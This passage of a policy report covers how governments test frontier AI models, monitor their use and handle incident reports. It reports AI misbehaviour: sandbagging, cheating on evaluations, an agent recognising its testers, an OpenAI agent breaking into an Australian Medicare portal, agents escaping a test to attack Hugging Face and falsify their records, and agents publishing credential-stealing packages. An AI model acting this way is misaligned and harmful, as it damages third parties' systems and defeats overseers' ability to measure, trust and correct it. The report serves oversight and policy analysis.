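A model can also score low because testers gave it too little computing power. UK AISI measures the longest hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14 for the most capable recent models. No model took over The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a laboratory that stopped at 10 million would have reported that none could.

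Newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so a test with a fixed limit increasingly underestimates them. But on a test of health questions, extra computing power soon stopped making a difference, probably because the model couldn't check its own answers.

A test can also become too easy. UK AISI's set included six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute could no longer measure the longest task the model could handle, because none of its tasks were long enough.

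Scores can also be too high. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a fault in the test can appear to have a skill it lacks, so testers need to read the record of what it did as well as the score.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". If it hid its skill at hacking, officials might approve of a release they would otherwise have questioned. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* tested ten ways of detecting this. Training a model on a correct demonstration of the task was a promising way to bring out hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove sandbagging.

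The method is still useful to a government that mainly wants to know what the model can do. But testers can use it only if the developer lets them retrain the model or does the retraining for them, which goes beyond what ordinary customers get.

It may be hard to keep a model from noticing that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source AI agent in an isolated test environment. Despite the staff's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its operators and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activities. A model that recognises a government laboratory could in principle behave better there than elsewhere.

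A test can also make a model's behavior look worse than it normally is. When UK AISI investigated the July incident, it couldn't determine to what extent Mythos 5 believed that the people it was deceiving were part of a fictional exercise. If the model did believe this, it might behave better in ordinary use than it did in the test.

### How long a test should last

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's release, so 30 days is enough for a basic test of hacking ability. With more time, testers could run more attempts with larger budgets, retrain the model to look for hidden skills or write harder tasks. The developer would also have more time to fix any problems the testers found. Studies of whether a model helps people with laboratory work may take more than a month because people work more slowly than computers.

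A longer test does little to rule out rare failures. Tripling the number of trials cuts the highest plausible failure rate to a third, for example from one in 1,000 to one in 3,000. With a billion uses a day, that rate could still mean more than 300,000 failures a day.

Delaying the limited release for testing also gives defenders less time to prepare. In July 2026, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an open-weight model matches a new closed model four months after the closed model is ready, a 90-day government test would leave trusted partners about one month to strengthen their systems, while a 30-day test would leave them about three. The institute based its estimate on only two open-weight models and warned that it might not hold for the recent jump in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.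 But if the gap is anywhere near that short, a long test would use up much of the time that the limited release is supposed to provide.

Several short tests would probably be more useful than a single long one. Testers could start with an early version, repeat the most important tests on the version the developer plans to release, and continue while trusted partners are using it. This would give them a better chance of noticing a change like the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. CAISI's agreements already allow testing before and after release, so this wouldn't require a new law, but developers would have to share models earlier than the White House framework reportedly asks them to.

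### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary agreements have given testers access that a legal right alone might not, including unreleased models and models with their filters turned off. A developer that cooperates only because the law requires it might provide the ordinary public version, answer questions slowly and argue about every request. An agreement is also easier to change than a law when testers need a new kind of access.

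The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse it, or agree to it for one model and not for the next. Developers with something to hide have less reason to take part. Testers may also hesitate to publish criticism if they need the company's permission to test again. METR acknowledged this risk in its own work for Anthropic.

A legal right to access would reduce both problems, especially if the law specified the model version, the level of safeguards and the technical help that testers could demand. The EU AI Office already has a right to demand access for evaluation, and the British government is seeking one. UK AISI and CAISI have so far tested models with developers' consent or after public release, so their tests provide no direct evidence of how well compelled access would work. A sensible law would probably keep the current agreements and let officials use their powers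 when a developer refused.

Such a law wouldn't have settled the September dispute by itself. If the British government had ordered Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the US government was asking it not to, the company would have had to defy one of them. Most of its staff and computers are in the United States, and it could have avoided at least some British pressure by not selling the model in Britain.

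## Watching how systems are used after release

After a general release, far more people use a model than any laboratory could recruit for a test, and they use it in ways that no tester planned. A government can learn from this use if it finds out where the model is being used, what people do with it and what happens as a result. Companies hold most of that information, and often no single company has all of it.

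### What tests leave out

Tests miss some failures that are too rare to turn up in a few thousand trials. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI paper by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), gives another reason: testers mostly work in controlled settings, while customers connect a model to other software and use it in changing circumstances. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the interaction of two AI systems as an example of something nobody can fully anticipate.

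Some harms also depend on how many organisations use the same model. Suppose a model slightly marks down job applicants with certain names. If one employer uses it to screen CVs, those applicants lose one chance of a job, but if most large employers use it, they lose out almost everywhere. A test could reveal the bias, but only usage data would show how many employers rely on the model.

### Three kinds of information

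*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information a government might want into three kinds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division.

"Model integration and usage information" shows which companies have built a model into their products, and in which industries and places. It might show that most hospital record software in a country runs on one model. "Application usage information" describes what people do with those products, such as whether nurses use the software to tidy their notes or to choose a dose. "Impact and incident information" covers the effects, from a single wrong dose to a change in the number of nursing jobs.

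Stein and colleagues wanted governments to link the three kinds of data, because each is hard to interpret alone. An official who has only the incident reports can't tell whether ten wrong doses came from 1,000 requests, which would be an alarming failure rate of 1%, or from 10 million, which would be one in a million and might be better than nurses manage without the software.

### Who holds the information

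A developer's model may reach the public through a host, which runs the model on its servers, and an application provider, which builds the product people use. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, but for other products different companies share them. Microsoft has hosted Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, for other companies to build on. Duolingo built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4.

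A host knows how many requests each customer sends. It also processes those requests, but customers often expect it not to read them. The application provider knows what its product is for and how people use it. Users know whether they followed the model's advice. The people affected may know the least about the model. For example, a rejected job applicant often doesn't know that AI screened their CV.

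Officials can get test results from a model's developer, but they can't rely on the developer alone for usage data. The developer may not know how people use its model unless the companies that build on it track this and share the information.

### Figures a government could request

Stein and colleagues listed figures that governments could start requesting, most of which have a precedent in another industry. The table shows five of them.

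| Figure | Use | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests by industry | Finding critical industries that depend heavily on a few models | Shows competitors where demand is unmet | US Census Bureau's survey of businesses' AI use |
| Requests by region | Comparing AI use with local economic results | Shows competitors which regions to enter | Regional statistics for digital inclusion policy |
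| Purpose, such as therapy or screening CVs | Deciding which uses need attention first | Shows competitors which uses to target | US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) monitoring of drug use |
| How much applications use tools, such as a web browser | Judging how far AI systems can act by themselves | The choice of tools may be a trade secret | None, since this is specific to AI |
| Minutes of downtime per month | Limiting harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already rewards reliability | UK Financial Conduct Authority's monitoring of payment firms such as Visa |

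Monitoring downtime has the closest precedent, because an outage of a payment network or a widely used model can stop thousands of businesses at once. Competition gives a company that hosts a model a reason to avoid outages, but not to worry about whether all the hospitals in a region depend on its service.

The industry figures may not show which industries rely on the model, because a host would probably record the industry of its direct customer. If a software company sells a scheduling tool to hospitals, for example, the hospitals' requests may count as use by the software industry. To see how much hospitals depend on the model, officials would also have to ask the software company.

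### A worked example

Suppose an energy regulator asks the main hosts and application providers how many requests electricity companies send to each model. The total is 100 million a month, and 70 million go to one model. This shows that the companies rely heavily on that model, but it doesn't yet show a danger, because staff may only be using it to write emails.

The regulator therefore asks what the requests are for. Most involve writing or searching documents, but 2% of the 70 million, or 1.4 million, help decide which power cuts repair crews should attend first. Nearly all of these requests come from three of the country's twelve network operators.

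It then compares these answers with the host's downtime figures and its own records of power cuts. The model was unavailable for 50 minutes during a storm. At the three operators that use it to direct crews, repairs took 40 minutes longer on average than in similar earlier storms, compared with 10 minutes longer at the other nine. If the storm would otherwise have delayed repairs equally at all twelve, the model's downtime added about 30 minutes to repairs at those three.

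That is a big assumption, since the storm may simply have been worse in the areas that the three operators serve. The regulator next asks the three for their records from that afternoon, which would show whether crews were waiting for instructions. If the crews set off as quickly as usual, the regulator can drop its theory. It also asks whether the three have a manual procedure and when they last practised it, and whether the other nine plan to buy the same tool. None of this requires reading anyone's conversations with the model.

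### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators already link information in this way. Stein and colleagues describe how the FDA combines doctors' observations with data on a drug's effects across the population. The agency can then require a new warning or, in extreme cases, remove the drug from sale. It also monitors how much people use a drug, so it can judge the number of bad reactions relative to use.

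Monitoring use after release is easier with a drug than with an AI model. A drug's formula stays the same, and a prescription records who should take it and how much. A developer may change its model within weeks, and the same customer may use it to write poems and interpret blood tests.

Drug monitoring also misses some harms. Doctors and patients don't report every side effect, and a report doesn't prove that the drug was the cause. A drug that slightly raises the risk of a common illness is especially hard to catch, because each case looks ordinary to the doctor. A chatbot could do similar damage if its advice made millions of people a little less likely to see a doctor. Hardly anyone would report an incident, so officials would have to compare large groups of people to find the effect.

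Stein and colleagues also warned that industry-funded monitoring can be low-quality, citing research on studies that drug companies funded after their products went on sale.

### What CAISI found

For their paper, Rao and colleagues started with 23 publications, including Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, and expanded the set to 87. In April and May 2025, CAISI held three workshops, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by topic. The result was six categories of monitoring, each with its own problems.

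| Category | What it checks | One problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too few reliable answers to compare its outputs with |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Records scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how users change their behaviour |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
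| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Incident records that miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other problems affected every category. Participants complained that there were no trusted standards, that companies had little incentive to share information, and that qualified staff were hard to find. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

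Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the publications, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggested that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, but the difference may also reflect who came to the workshops. The paper is a useful catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't test any monitoring method.

It also deliberately leaves out the spread of AI through the economy and broader social trends. It would help a hospital monitor its own system, but it would not help a health ministry find out how many hospitals depend on the same model.

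### What governments collect

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about their use of AI. It sends questions to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees had recently used AI by October 2026, compared with 21.1% of companies with five to nine employees.

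Changes in the survey question's wording have made the trend hard to follow. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest companies said yes that September. It then asked about use in any business function, and by February about 30% said yes. Someone who missed the change might conclude that AI use had more than doubled in five months. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", which could confuse some businesses.

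The question also doesn't cover which model a business uses, so the answers can't reveal reliance on a single one. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most companies used it lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs were small and somewhat mixed so far, and effects on productivity were also small. A small average effect could still hide a large one in a few occupations.

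In April 2026, Anthropic said it would share data from its Economic Index, a study of how people use its Claude models, to help the Australian government track AI adoption and its effects on workers, Reuters reported. Their agreement, published by the Australian Government (2026), mentions "drawing on" the index to study the economy, particularly natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. It doesn't specify any figures that Anthropic must supply, and it has no legal effect.

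The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced that same month, would create a voluntary system through which all developers and their business customers could send the Labor Department totals of AI use by type of task, place and age group. The office of Senator Budd, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an endorsement from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group.

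The bill would do little to help the energy regulator in the example. It doesn't list industries among the data to collect, and the department couldn't publish figures for any particular company. The data would also be at least 91 days old. The bill is meant to inform labour policy and would be more useful for that.

The EU's code of practice requires developers that have signed its safety chapter to monitor their own models after release, and the AI Office can learn about the results from their reports.

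### What developers publish

The index that Australia plans to use tracks Claude use in every US state and across hundreds of occupations. Anthropic also reports whether people work with the model or delegate whole tasks to it. A government would find it hard to get this much detail from a survey, because people don't remember every request they make.

But the index covers only one company's models, and people who choose Claude may differ from those who choose a competitor. It also can't show what people did with the answers. Heavy use in an occupation could mean that jobs are being lost or that the same staff are getting more done.

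Companies publish much less about harm than about how people use AI. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from a non-profit group that includes AI companies, examined 13 organisations that provide models. It found that the public had more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but didn't know how common harms or serious incidents were. For example, providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

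*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and usage and its effects were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The fall partly reflects new indicators and a different set of companies, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared.

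The two assessments differ partly because a few companies publish far more than the rest. Partnership on AI rated the leading companies' progress on sharing usage information as "significant". A government relying on these publications would know most about the companies that were already open.

### Protecting users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and political opinions. Stein and Dunlop warned that governments would limit political freedom if they scanned these conversations, and that the danger grows as politics becomes more authoritarian. Some companies already scan chats for state-backed hackers, but a company that closes an account has much less power over a person than a government does.

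One solution is to let the company analyse the conversations and give the government only the totals. Anthropic has a tool for this called Clio, which summarises many conversations at once. According to Rao and colleagues, its designers acknowledged that more privacy means less detail and that the tool can't establish what a user intended. If such a tool hid every topic with fewer than 1,000 users, it would protect people with a rare disease but also hide 200 people asking about the same poison.

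Researchers can ask users to donate their chats. The WildChat project collected about a million conversations with ChatGPT this way. But people who know someone will read their chats may behave differently, and criminals are unlikely to volunteer.

A narrower approach is to monitor only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would leave private conversations alone, but it would miss harm to people who use a chatbot at home, such as those who become dependent on it. A government could study such harm by surveying users, which at least lets people decide what to reveal.

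Officials don't need to see conversations to get most of the figures in the first table. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised data from payment companies and uses it to track the economy. AI companies could report requests by industry and minutes of downtime in the same way.

### Commercial secrets and cost

Figures on industries and regions could show a competitor where to sell next. A government can reduce this problem by keeping each company's figures confidential and publishing only combined totals, after a delay. Stein and colleagues pointed out that publication could also help the economy by encouraging competition. They warned against promising companies full confidentiality, since that can set commercial interests against public safety.

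Having to report some figures would also give companies a bad incentive. If a company has to report how many accounts it closes for misuse, it can make its record look better by searching less thoroughly. Officials would therefore also need to know how the company searches for misuse.

Participants in CAISI's workshops worried about the cost of monitoring, especially when people have to check results. Sampling can keep this down. For a random sample of *n* conversations, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* is about:

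1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A random sample of 10,000 conversations has a margin of error of at most about one percentage point, whether the full total is a million or a billion. That is accurate enough to show, for example, that a third of requests concern health. But a sample is likely to miss rare harms, just as a short test is. To find those, a company has to search all its conversations automatically or rely on reports from users.

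The government also has to decide who pays. If companies pay for their own monitoring, officials need enough staff to check its quality.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use their copies of it. Partnership on AI found that guidance on reporting the effects of such models was hard to put into practice, which reduced reporting.

Much of the use of open-weight models can still be tracked. Many businesses get these models from a cloud company, which can count requests just as it does for a closed model. Others run a model on servers they rent and have the records themselves. Officials could ask these companies for the same figures, though they would have to contact many more of them.

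Surveys like the Census Bureau's also cover open-weight models, because the data comes from users instead of whoever hosts the model. Another method is to look for signs of AI in published text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) applied this method to published government documents to estimate how much officials use language models. The method needs no data from developers, but it can't detect use that leaves no public text.

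Developers can also embed a hidden pattern, or watermark, in a model's output to make it traceable. Rao and colleagues cited research warning that hostile users may easily remove watermarks from text. Watermarks are therefore more useful for tracking ordinary use than for catching criminals. Criminals who run a downloaded model at home won't answer surveys or send logs to a regulator, so officials will probably learn of the misuse only after the harm is discovered.

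## Receiving incident reports and investigating them

Some harms never show up in usage figures, so a government learns about them only if someone reports them. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), proposed an "adverse event" reporting system for AI in the United States, like those for medicines and transport. Its designers would have to decide which events count, who reports them, what goes into a report, when it is due, who can see it, and how the law punishes or protects the people involved. Officials would wait for reports instead of searching for problems. That costs less than auditing or licensing, but it works only if people notice incidents and are willing to report them.

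### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June it failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November.

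| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, and the national cyber security centre learns of it | 88 |
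| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, then reported it to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. Investigators had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised.

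Of the 97 days, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and 14 more before Albanese told the public. A legal reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days but not the 54, because such deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident.

### What counts as an incident

Legislators have to decide whether reportable incidents include near misses. Near misses are central in aviation, where the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand defines a "serious incident" as one in which an accident nearly occurred. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase mainly for harm that has already happened. The code of practice under the Act uses "near miss" for a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't.

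Near misses happen more often than disasters, so officials can learn from them before anyone dies. But a nurse correcting a chatbot's wrong dose is also a near miss, and no office could read a report on every such case. Gailmard and colleagues warned that broad or vague reporting requirements can discourage reporting or swamp a system with poor data. They would start by requiring reports only of severe, narrowly defined events, and would invite voluntary reports of the rest.

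California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which both laws define identically and narrowly. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the laws' high threshold for casualties or damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

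In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out that SB 53 will often not cover such events, or even the theft of weights by a foreign state. It also doubted that developers can confidently judge whether an incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A California executive order now requires state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

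LawAI would replace the judgment with a list of observable events that developers would have to report whether or not anyone was harmed, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. Australian aviation already works this way. The reportable events listed in guidance from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2022) include two aircraft coming closer together than the required separation, which can be measured.

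LawAI's list also includes any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls. That could cover trivial events, such as an agent editing a file it was told to leave alone, and a company running millions of agents might see many of these a day. A regulator could let companies send totals for the trivial cases and full reports for the rest.

### How the EU's definition may miss serious events

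The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. The Act doesn't require them to report other incidents, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025).

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the definition doesn't suit frontier models. Legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

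- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face attack involved about 1,200 agents, some of which falsified the records of what they had done. But nobody died, EU law doesn't treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and there was no public sign of a serious breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining ground for mandatory reporting is harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty under EU law to report the attack, though it did report it to the AI Office. California's law, by contrast, expressly includes intangible property.

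The European Commission has tried to fix this. Its guidelines and the code of practice both treat a "serious cybersecurity breach" as a serious incident. LawAI found this reading convincing, because the reporting duty exists to inform officials about systemic risks and the EU's courts consider both a law's wording and its purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. But neither document is binding, and neither explains what makes a breach serious. The law firm Latham & Watkins made a similar complaint about the code in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, noting that the open questions give developers some leeway.

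Internal models may also fall outside the duty. The Act mostly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. LawAI thought the incident was probably covered anyway, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and OpenAI released that model on 9 July. If every model involved had been internal, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker. Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, supports covering internal models because it calls for developers to report when "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. However, the Act's exemption for research supports excluding them.

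In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about the incident. LawAI suggested that the unclear definition may partly explain why. This inference is plausible, but OpenAI may have had other reasons.

The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty by amending its guidelines. LawAI wants it to confirm that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and that a near miss does too if it reveals a materially higher systemic risk. This would be quick, but a company facing a fine could argue in court that guidelines can't widen a definition in an Act. Amending the Act itself would take longer but be less open to that challenge.

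### Who has to report

All of these laws put the duty on the developer, which has the records and may be the only party that knows what its agents did. The Medicare case supports this choice, since Services Australia apparently did not know that anyone had entered its portal until OpenAI emailed it.

Victims and users are better placed to notice other harms, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper on American policy, includes both among those who can report incidents. California and New York let the public report critical safety incidents, but require officials to review only the developers' reports. In Europe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that have signed the code's safety chapter must look for incidents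 in the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users a clear way to report them.

SB 53 also requires a report only if the incident involves a model above the law's compute threshold. Public data doesn't show whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was above it. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would cover dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold.

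### The deadlines side by side

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | On discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
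| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 days for others | When the developer becomes aware |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the code's two shortest deadlines. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the two-day deadline applies even if the company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption.

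A short deadline gives officials time to limit the damage, but the first report will contain guesses and mistakes. The code therefore requires updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a slow company can put off the final report as long as it keeps sending updates.

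California and New York ask for much less. An initial report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Later corrections are optional, but the New York office can write rules that require more information after an incident.

### Whether these laws would have covered the Medicare breach

Suppose that each rule had applied to OpenAI's agent and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

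| Rule | Would it have required a report? | Due date if the breach had counted |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. Nobody died or suffered an injury, and nothing made public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons | 15 August |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not, because there was no physical damage | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |

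OpenAI's email on 10 September was therefore later than any of the fixed deadlines would have allowed, but perhaps only the code, which OpenAI has signed, would have required a report. LawAI noted that OpenAI had not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach.

Services Australia needed the information most, because it had a weakness to repair, but even a report filed on time would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. The state laws don't require developers to notify the victim of an attack by their agent. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government, while California's law lists only the state's own authorities and the federal government. OpenAI knew by 12 August about a weakness in a government website that somebody else might have found. A separate duty to warn the victim promptly would have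 helped more than any of the deadlines in the table.

### Sorting reports by urgency

Australian aviation rules set out in advance, based on the type of event and the type of flight, whether an operator must report immediately, send a written report within 72 hours or not report at all. Operators therefore don't have to decide during an emergency how serious it is. The EU code's graded deadlines do something similar for AI.

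To judge how urgent a report is, officials need to know how much damage has been done, whether the harm is continuing, and who else is exposed. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, but the weakness was still open and the same developer's agents might have entered other systems.

Services Australia treated the email like any other tip-off. Staff found it in a daily check of the inbox on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began verifying the claim on Monday. The agency's security centre works around the clock, so a dedicated channel to it would probably have saved several days. New York's law requires large developers to give officials three named contacts, and governments could just as easily give developers a contact who is available at night.

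### Learning or blame

People who expect punishment have a good reason not to report incidents. American aviation largely solved this problem in 1976 by having NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, collect reports on the regulator's behalf. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

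Australia's Department of Home Affairs' *Industry guidance transport security incident reporting* describes a similar "just culture" approach. A transport company avoids enforcement action if it voluntarily reports an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the department asks, the company must also investigate and report its findings within 21 days. OpenAI's 29-day delay would have disqualified it. These conditions matter because unconditional immunity would let a careless company escape the consequences of its mistakes just by admitting them.

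The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the Commission hasn't promised to waive penalties. LawAI suggested that the AI Office could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them instead of fining them. Even then, victims could sue, so a company's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible.

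### Why many incidents go unreported

Medicine has decades of experience with reporting, but most side effects still go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with the true number of reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

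If 94% of drug reactions go unreported, 60 reports represent 1,000 reactions. If doctors then reported 12% of reactions instead of 6%, the number of reports would double without any more harm to patients. Drug regulators therefore use reports mainly to spot new kinds of harm, not to count cases. NASA's aviation reports are used the same way, because pilots choose whether to send them.

AI developers could do better than doctors at reporting incidents, because a computer can search the records of everything their agents did. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched the records from those months more thoroughly. A competitor that has published fewer cases may have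 safer agents, or it may not have searched its records.

A duty to report incidents can discourage companies from looking for them, so LawAI would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. In the Medicare case, such a rule might have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

### Who can investigate

The developer usually investigates first because the evidence is on its computers, but that evidence can disappear quickly. According to act legal, the European Commission wants developers to keep records continuously because signs of a coming incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. LawAI recommends that California require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

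After a plane crash, many countries send independent investigators to find the cause rather than assign blame. No public body that monitors frontier models has that role for AI, so investigations fall to agencies whose main work is something else.

| Who could investigate | Current powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reviews reports | SB 53 doesn't let it demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report |
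| California's Department of Justice | General powers of investigation | Not designed for AI incidents |
| New York's new office | Reviews reports from January 2027 and can write rules on further information | It has no record yet |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | The Act may not cover research and internal models |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents and testimony | Looks for violations of consumer protection law |
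| Police and prosecutors | Can investigate crimes | Hard to prove intent when an agent acted by itself |

LawAI would let the California office compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. These powers would make the office much more like an air accident investigator, though it would need technical staff to use them well.

The Federal Trade Commission has already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The commission can find out whether the companies misled customers, but that may not explain why an agent behaved as it did.

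American prosecutors might be able to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI calls this argument plausible but predicts that courts will struggle with questions of intent and corporate responsibility. It therefore recommends that Congress cover developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. In Australia, Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether the Medicare breach involved an offence and whether to refer it to the federal police. He also ordered a review of how the country responds to AI-related cyber incidents, and his government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

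By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other systems, how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal investigation could produce a ruling on whether the Act covers internal models, particularly if either company challenges it in court.

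### Confidential reports and shared lessons

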